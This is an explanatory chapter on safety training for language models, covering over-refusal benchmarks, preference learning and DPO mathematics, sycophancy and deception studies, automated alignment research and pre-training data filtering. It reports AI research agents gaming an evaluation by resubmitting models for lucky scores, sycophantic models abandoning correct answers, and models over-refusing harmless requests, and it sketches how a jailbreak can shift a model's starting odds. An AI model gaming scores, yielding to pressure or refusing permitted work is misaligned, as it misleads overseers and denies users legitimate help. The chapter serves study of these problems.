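A model that says more to a malicious user has more chances to reveal something harmful. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably minor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a similar weakness. The model sometimes refused an explicit request but then gave related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for an injection but explained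 how to make the injection safer. Anthropic's grading is deliberately strict, and many of these responses discouraged drug use, so some readers would consider them good harm reduction.

A developer can also make refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a steering method that does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals. This would help users whose requests the model is right to refuse more than users it should have answered.

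### Measuring over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it declines a request it could have answered safely. Measuring this requires a set of prompts the model should answer and a way to count refusals. Cui and colleagues point out that ordinary prompts are a poor choice because models refuse so few of them.

Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench from harmful prompts. They used Mixtral to write up to 2,000 in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and to rewrite each into five prompts meant to be harmless but still likely to trigger a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, and about 80,000 passed. Cui and colleagues also published a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models, and a set of 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything.

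Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set, and an early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49%. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless prompts from the hard subset, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Most of the models apparently differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones. Newer models tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

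In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gave results for four newer models on 1,263 prompts drawn at random from the full set:

| Model | False refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8.0% | 6.4–9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3% | 6.8–9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.0% | 1.3–2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 1.3–2.9% |

The two lower scores may be close to the best this test can measure. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful. In Meta's sample that would be up to about 23 prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused about 25. Nobody can tell how many of those refusals were mistakes without reading the refused prompts.

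Measured refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Meta counts any response with an explicit phrase such as "I cannot help with that", even if useful suggestions follow. GPT-5's reply about fireworks would have counted under this definition, and the definition may explain part of GPT-5.4's higher rate. A response that leaves out the important detail without saying so doesn't count, although it may be no more useful to the person who asked.

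A low refusal rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on others. Meta found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused 20.9% of harmless or borderline tasks for AI agents and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 6.9%, though the two had similar rates on OR-Bench.

All four models now have successors. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model makes fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessors and handles harmful requests more safely, but it shows the comparison only as a chart. Anthropic gives figures for its own set of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. It ran this set and a matching set of harmful requests without the classifiers it normally uses with its models.

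| Model | Harmful requests handled harmlessly, API | The same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | The same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The API figures are for the model alone. On claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, the model also receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. With it, all four models handled harmful requests better but refused more harmless ones. The weights were the same in both settings, so the instructions must have shifted the boundary between answering and refusing. A model that handles harmful requests better than another doesn't necessarily refuse more harmless ones. Fable 5 did better than Sonnet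 5 on both measures in both settings.

These rates can't be compared with the OR-Bench ones, because Anthropic didn't select its prompts to trigger refusals. They also no longer describe the latest models, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced successors on November 9.

The trade-off is easier to see in security work, where the same task can serve an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but also refused malicious ones least often. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, by contrast, refused malicious security requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more.

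### Why most refusals fall on harmless requests

A 2% over-refusal rate sounds low, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The share of all refusals that fall on harmless requests is then

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qd}$$

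If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones and 999,900 harmless ones. A model that refuses every harmful request and 2% of the harmless ones makes 100 correct refusals and 19,998 mistaken ones, so 99.5% of its refusals are mistakes. For even half of its refusals to be correct, it would have to refuse only 0.01% of harmless requests.

The same arithmetic shows why refusing requests because they contain particular words works so badly. Even if a word is 100 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones, a request containing it has only about a 1% chance of being harmful, so about 99% of the refusals based on that word would be of harmless requests.

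The 2% in this example is questionable because it resembles the better scores on OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues designed to provoke refusals. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot mainly such questions. OpenAI likewise warns that error rates on its own difficult safety tests "are not representative of average production traffic".

Correcting for this lowers the over-refusal rate, but most refusals may still be mistakes. Suppose only 1% of harmless requests are as tricky as those in the test, and the model never refuses the rest. The over-refusal rate then drops from 2% to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 harmless requests, which most users would rarely notice. But a million requests would still produce about 200 mistaken refusals and 100 correct ones, so two-thirds of refusals would be mistakes.

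Some users also send more tricky requests than others. A toxicologist or a security engineer may send little else, so the hard test is closer to their ordinary use. At a refusal rate of 2% per request, such a user has about an even chance of at least one refusal in 35 requests.

Hard tests also need fewer prompts to compare models. If a model mistakenly refuses 0.02% of harmless requests, a developer would have to check about 50,000 random ones to find ten mistaken refusals, and far more to tell whether a new model was better than the last. A hard test can show the difference with a thousand prompts, but only for the kinds of request it contains. Developers still have to sample real traffic to measure how often a model refuses its users.

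Developers can also use base rates to decide how cautious a model should be. In Anthropic's tests, the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5.1's share of harmless responses to harmful requests by 4.86 points and its over-refusal rate by 0.34 points. If those rates held across the million requests above, the prompt would prevent about five harmful responses and cause about 3,400 mistaken refusals, or about 700 for each harmful response prevented. If only 1% of harmless requests were as sensitive as Anthropic's test prompts, that ratio would be about seven. Seven mistaken refusals could be well worth accepting to prevent one harmful response about biological weapons but too many to prevent one about shoplifting, so developers have reason to set the boundary separately for each category.

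Another way to make refusals more likely to be correct is to be stricter only where harmful requests are more common. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model stricter about what it refuses for users flagged as potentially high-risk. If 1 in 100 of these users' requests were harmful, a model that refused every harmful request and 2% of the rest would be mistaken in about two-thirds of its refusals, compared with 99.5% in the general population.

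Guardrails can also produce false positives. To reduce them, Anthropic changed the biology safeguards around Claude Fable 5 in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The safeguards still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

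## Safety preference data and reward

SFT gives a model responses to imitate but cannot mark a response as bad. Preference training can, because each example pairs a better response with a worse one. It also suits safety work because people often find it easier to say which of two responses is safer than to write the ideal response.

### What a pair contains and who labels it

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For the chemistry question from the first section, the chosen response might explain the compound's uses and dangers, and the rejected one might give the full procedure. For a harmless question about storing the same compound in a warehouse, a helpful answer would be chosen and a refusal rejected.

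People can label the pairs, as they did for GPT-4, but other models now do much of the labeling. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe where the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. For about 125,000 of them, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, so the label depends only on which model wrote each response. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 cover longer conversations.

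The two responses in a preference pair have to differ enough in quality for the model to learn from them. Ettinger and colleagues at first saw no gains from their GPT-judged pairs, probably because nearly all the models that generated the responses were good. They then always included weaker models and used the worst response as the rejected one.

The safety examples in both stages come from three public datasets:

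| Dataset | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,957 | 2,203 |
| WildGuardMix | 49,373 | 12,037 |
| WildJailbreak | 49,965 | 12,431 |
| All safety data | 110,295 (5.1%) | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| All data | 2,152,112 | 259,922 |

Tice and colleagues used this recipe for their models. Their main text gives rounder figures, with 150,000 safety examples among 2.15 million conversations and 26,000 safety pairs among 270,000. The first figure is too high, because their own breakdown by dataset adds up to the totals in the table. Preference training took five hours on six chips, a tiny fraction of the computing time for a full training run.

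### From labels to a reward

Most preference training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 to rank things from paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, called its reward, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often a labeler prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

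Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A gap of 0 between their rewards means that labelers split evenly, and a gap of 2 means that 88% prefer the response with the higher reward. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves these percentages unchanged, so rewards can only be compared between responses to the same prompt.

The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now outputs a single number. Its loss is low when it gives the chosen response the higher number:

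$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model has weights $\phi$. A pair that it ranks correctly with a reward gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap adds 2.13.

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses with a high reward. Without any restraint, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT:

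$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The new model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models is zero when their probabilities match and grows as they become more different. A larger weight $\beta$ on this divergence keeps the new model closer to the reference model.

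### The ideal solution

This objective has an exact solution for any single prompt. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor must be whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1, so

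$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is concave, so this is the maximum. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request in only two ways. Before training, it gives the harmful answer with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.3. The harmful answer has a reward of −1, the refusal has a reward of +1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The harmful answer's weight becomes $0.7\times e^{-2}=0.095$ and the refusal's becomes $0.3\times e^{2}=2.217$. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.312, gives the probabilities after training, which are 0.96 for the refusal and 0.04 for the harmful answer.

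In terms of odds, training multiplied the odds of a refusal by $e^{4}$, or about 55. The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal:

| $\beta$ | Odds of refusal multiplied by | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 99.92% | 0.08% |

No finite reward reduces the probability of the harmful answer to zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive. This kind of training only changes the probabilities of answers the reference model could already write. With a 4% chance per attempt, a user who asks 17 times has about a 50% chance of getting the harmful answer at least once.

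The solution also preserves the relative probabilities of harmful answers with the same reward. If the reference model was ten times as likely to write a correct procedure as a garbled one, and the reward model gives both −1, the correct one is still ten times as likely after training. Both are now rare, but the model retains its knowledge of which is correct. Filtering the pre-training data changes the other factor in the formula, which is the reference model's probability of writing each answer.

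A jailbreak can exploit this by changing the starting odds. Suppose a user finds a prompt that would make the reference model give the harmful answer 99% of the time, perhaps by including the first half of that answer. With the same rewards and $\beta$, training still multiplies the odds of a refusal by 55, but the trained model gives the harmful answer 64% of the time. The real result could be worse, since the reward model may not detect the danger in such an unusual prompt.

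### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and can be unstable. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It starts by rearranging the ideal solution to express the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

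The term with $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

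In the example, the probability of the refusal rose from 0.3 to 0.96, and that of the harmful answer fell from 0.7 to 0.04. The first term in the bracket is then 0.58 and the second is −1.42. Their difference is 2, which equals the gap between the original rewards.

### Where real training departs from the ideal

The ideal solution treats every prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on one dangerous request therefore changes the network's responses to other prompts. Safety training depends on this generalization because no dataset contains every dangerous request, but the same generalization also leads to over-refusal.

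DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen refusal with probability 0.2, gives the rejected harmful answer with probability 0.5, and writes something else the rest of the time. If training lowers the first two probabilities to 0.15 and 0.01, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.15 at a $\beta$ of 0.5. The remaining 0.84 of the probability is now on responses that nobody labeled.

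Rewards may not be finite either. If every labeler prefers the refusal, no finite reward gap fits the labels perfectly, so the loss keeps pushing the probability of the harmful answer towards zero. In practice, training stops long before that. Tice and colleagues trained on the pairs once, with a low learning rate and a $\beta$ of 5. Under the loss above, that $\beta$ means the model fits a pair with 88% probability once the odds of the chosen response rise 1.5-fold, which is a change of about 0.2% per token over a 200-token response.

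Some developers drop the penalty in reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues removed it, which they describe as common practice, and found that training stayed stable. Without the penalty, an ideally optimized model would always give the response with the highest reward. In practice, the model stays near its starting point because the number of training steps is limited and the change at each step is capped.

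Their reinforcement learning data also has no safety category. It covers mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, although one source of chat prompts, the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, contains some safety prompts. Refusals can evidently become more or less reliable during training that isn't designed to change them. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety score fell from 89.9 to 87.6 in this stage, while a longer run of the same training raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 68.8 to 83.6.

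### Written rules in place of human labels

Human labels are slow to collect and can become wrong when policy changes. Since 2022, developers have increasingly written down what they want and had a model do the labeling.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, trained a model to be harmless in two steps. First, the model answered harmful prompts, criticized each answer in light of a written principle, and rewrote it, and the developers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. Then the model produced pairs of responses, and a second model judged which response in each pair fit a principle better. These judgments replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the reward model, but people still labeled which responses were more helpful.

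OpenAI had already used GPT-4 to grade responses against written rules. In 2024 it described a more systematic version, rule-based rewards. The developer splits the policy into small statements that are either true or false of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it lectures the user. A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a weighted sum of the estimates becomes a safety score:

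$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y)=r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x,y)$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability of statement $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. If the company decides that refusals should no longer include an apology, it can change a weight instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, teaches the model the rules. In the reinforcement learning stage, which follows the SFT stage described in the previous section, a judge model with access to the policy scores the final answers. The judge doesn't see the model's written reasoning, because rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach the model to hide what it is doing.

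Tice and colleagues describe Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment as common at the leading labs by 2026. OpenAI's safe-completion training from 2025 also grades responses against a written policy. The Allen Institute used GPT-4.1 and model size to assign its labels.

Replacing human labelers with a model changes the kind of error in the data. If people pick the wrong response at random 10% of the time, the reward gap shrinks to about 2.2, but the better response still gets the higher reward. A model that always misjudges one kind of response reverses the gap for that kind, and more labels from the same model won't correct this.

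### Errors that no single pair reveals

Blank and colleagues found an error of this sort in the Olmo 3 data. They studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back in 11 ways. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 abandoned its correct answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

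Almost nothing in the pairs looks like sycophancy. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. The cause appears to be a difference between the two models that wrote the responses, since Qwen3-32B gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

The formulas explain how this can happen. If one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$, the log of how much likelier $C$ is to write the response. Substituting it into the ideal solution gives

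$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training therefore favours everything that $C$ does more often than $R$, including habits the developer never considered. When Blank and colleagues trained only on the pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate was 35%, and it fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels. Across 15 models trained on other pairs of teachers, the ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the student's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs barely helped, which suggests that the signal was spread thinly across the data.

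A habit of refusing or complying could pass from teacher to student in the same way. Qwen3-32B scored 81.6 on the Olmo team's safety tests, compared with 92.1 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model after SFT, so a less safe model wrote many of the chosen responses. This may help explain why Olmo's score dropped during preference training, but the evidence is weak because the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose slightly at the same stage.

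Response length can also bias a reward. Larger models tend to write longer responses, which judges tend to prefer, so Ettinger and colleagues kept only chat pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. A reward that favours length is a particular problem for safety because a full answer to a dangerous question is usually much longer than a refusal.

### Misuse and deception

Preference data can only reward differences that appear between its paired responses, and most publicly available safety data concerns misuse. Tice and colleagues point out that the three Olmo datasets focus on topics such as dangerous capabilities and toxic text, not the deception and power seeking covered by their own test. They blame this mismatch for the odd result that post-training made their best-behaved model slightly worse.

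A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still lie about its own work, because refusing harmful requests and reporting honestly are different behaviours, needed in different situations. Preference pairs about deception are also harder to label. A labeller can see that a response contains a recipe for a poison, but to recognise a lie they need to know what the model had reason to believe.

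In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods to reduce ten alignment failures that already have public benchmarks: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared their results.

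A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% would close half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They couldn't train on benchmark data or on the output of a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

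Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Most of the gains carried over to larger models and to simulated conversations with an AI auditor.

The method for deception used 2,000 to 2,600 targeted examples, including pairs of passages that differed only in whether one statement was true or false. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by reacting to the wording alone. But deception here meant stating a falsehood under pressure when the model knew the right answer, so the result is much weaker evidence about a model that deceives its overseers to reach its own goal.

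The agents used preference training in 28% of their 1,601 methods, compared with 56% for SFT, and in 95% of their methods for power seeking. In 63% of methods, they added something to keep the model near its starting point, such as a KL penalty or some ordinary training data. In a separate test on sycophancy, plain SFT closed at most 6% of the gap, SFT with a KL term closed 18.7%, and unrestricted methods closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that better examples alone would not have been enough.

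### How the agents compared with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search.

The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour because they could test and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, which a researcher might have fixed after seeing the results. For deception, Anthropic's chart shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the researchers' figure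 is an average over six people. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human proposal at only 20%.

The capability checks were loose too. Instruction following got worse for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods passed because each drop was within the margin of error. Ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, so the methods probably did make instruction following worse.

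Monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result. Mistakes that don't involve cheating may be harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research can look convincing and still contain errors that both humans and agents miss. Benchmarks reduce this risk only if they measure the right thing. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

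The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing the training data. Its best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but the early version already had some alignment training, and the test covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. Nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

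### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Two labelers can prefer different responses to the same prompt without either being wrong if one is asked which response is more helpful and the other is asked which is less harmful. The first may pick a detailed answer and the second a refusal. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both labels, the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward gap of zero, and training leaves the odds of one response relative to the other unchanged. Developers therefore usually score helpfulness and harmlessness separately and choose how to combine the scores. For safe completions, OpenAI multiplies them.

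Chen and colleagues measured how much the need to avoid over-refusal limits safety training. For a week, twelve agents tried to improve ten safety scores at once on the open model GLM-4-32B. The evaluator rejected any version that over-refused measurably more than the original. The best accepted version scored 21.6 out of 100, and the best rejected version scored 48.0. The rejected version closed 43% of the gap on help with harmful tasks and 58% on self-harm, compared with 9% and 13% for the accepted one. Over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections, and in 84 of 90 on a 72-billion-parameter model.

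The trade-off may be less severe than these scores suggest. On a scale from 1, for no unjustified refusal, to 10, for refusing a plainly harmless request, the rejected version averaged 1.87 and the limit was 1.02. Some developers would accept that much extra caution for more than twice the safety gain. But the ratings came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores, so they provide little evidence of how often the model would refuse ordinary users' requests.

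## Filtering the pre-training data

Refusal and preference training leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Developers filter pre-training data to keep that knowledge out altogether, so that a successful jailbreak gives an attacker little useful information. To do this, they must find the documents that contain it among hundreds of millions, without using much compute or discarding too much other text.

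### Building a filter

The developer first has to define the target domain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They based their definition of medicine mostly on what three medical benchmarks test. It includes symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but excludes psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. Another developer could reasonably define the domain differently and would get a different filter.

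Next, the developer labels a sample of text. A large language model can do this well, but running one over a whole pre-training corpus would cost too much. The developer therefore uses the labeled sample to train a much smaller classifier, which scores every document in the corpus. The developer then removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest.

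For a fair comparison, the filtered and unfiltered models should train on the same amount of text. Otherwise, the filtered model might do worse just because it trained on less. In an Anthropic experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) kept the amounts equal by drawing the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool.

### Precision and recall

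A classifier can fail by missing hazardous documents or by flagging harmless ones. Recall is the share of hazardous documents the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are hazardous. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents the classifier flags.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous, and a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate:

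| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
| All | 1,094,000 | 98,906,000 | 100,000,000 |

Precision is 95,000 out of 1,094,000, or 8.7%, so about ten of every eleven documents removed are harmless. As with mistaken refusals, this happens because harmless items vastly outnumber harmful ones.

False positives do less harm in pre-training filtering, but they are concentrated in subjects close to the one being filtered. A filter for chemical weapons rarely flags a recipe or a football report, but often flags a chemistry lecture. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents includes two million on chemistry and biology. If the filter wrongly removed 1% of the corpus, and nearly all of those documents came from these two subjects, the model would lose about half of its training data on them. Losing the same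 1% at random would hardly matter, since the developer has already discarded most of the web as spam and duplicates.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. A lower threshold might raise recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 5%. The filter would then leave only 1,000 hazardous documents but remove about five million harmless ones.

Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but this score can be misleading when hazardous documents are rare. The filter in the table would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set where half the documents are hazardous, but its F1 score on the corpus is 0.16.

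Recall is also hard to check on a real corpus. A developer can estimate precision by reading a few hundred removed documents. To estimate recall, they have to find what the filter missed, and in this example only about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining documents is hazardous.

In practice, filters often favour recall over precision. In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a list of biology terms caught 98% of the target documents in a test, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. Even the most compute-intensive filter used less than 1% of the training run's compute.

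### Documents or tokens

Rathi and Radford compared two ways to filter medical content from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Document filtering deletes a whole page if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering targets only the medical words and phrases and leaves the rest of the page.

The document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in their corpus, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Meanwhile, 77% of all documents contained at least some medical tokens. Filtering whole documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still leaves plenty of medical text in other documents.

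Token filtering comes in two forms. Loss masking multiplies each token's loss by a mask $m_t$, which is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With loss masking, the model is not trained to predict the medical tokens but still receives them as context for the words that follow, so it may learn something about them indirectly. Token removal uses the same mask and also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which prevents this indirect learning but leaves gaps in the text.

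Token filtering needs a label for every token, which few datasets have. Rathi and Radford made theirs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which match a recognizable subject. They used one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B and had Claude models pick out about 600 medical features. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count, not just the last word.

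This was too slow for the full corpus, so they trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens. It reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security, depending on the surrounding words. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.812 for one built on ModernBERT-large, a bigger general-purpose model.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of the corpus. To compare the methods fairly, they also trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of tokens removed. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering did less damage to the model's predictions of biology papers.

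### What "7,000 times less compute" means

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as a compute slowdown. They first plot how an unfiltered model's loss on medical text falls as training compute grows. They then take a filtered model's medical loss and read off how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio of the two:

$$S = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

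An unfiltered model needed about 7,000 times less compute to match the medical loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal, and about 30 times less to match one trained with document filtering.

The ratio can be converted to an equivalent model size. In these experiments, training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the models with token removal and document filtering predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models with 22 million and 330 million parameters, respectively.

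There are two reasons to be cautious about the larger figure, 7,000. Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so a moderate difference in loss becomes an enormous ratio of compute. The figure also appears to depend on extending the curve past the models that Rathi and Radford trained, since a model with 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in the series. The figure of 30 is well within the range they trained. Neither figure is an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend to restore the knowledge.

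The slowdown grew with model size, because the filtered models' medical loss fell more slowly as compute increased. Suppose the unfiltered loss is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$ and the filtered loss to $C^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ smaller than $\alpha$, and measure compute from the point where the two curves meet. Setting the losses equal gives

$$S = C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the slowdown by ten. It is still unknown whether the curves stay straight for much larger models.

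### What the filtered models could still do

Token filtering acts directly on the loss of medical tokens, so loss is a slightly unfair test of it. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions and about as well as the unfiltered model on science and humanities questions outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

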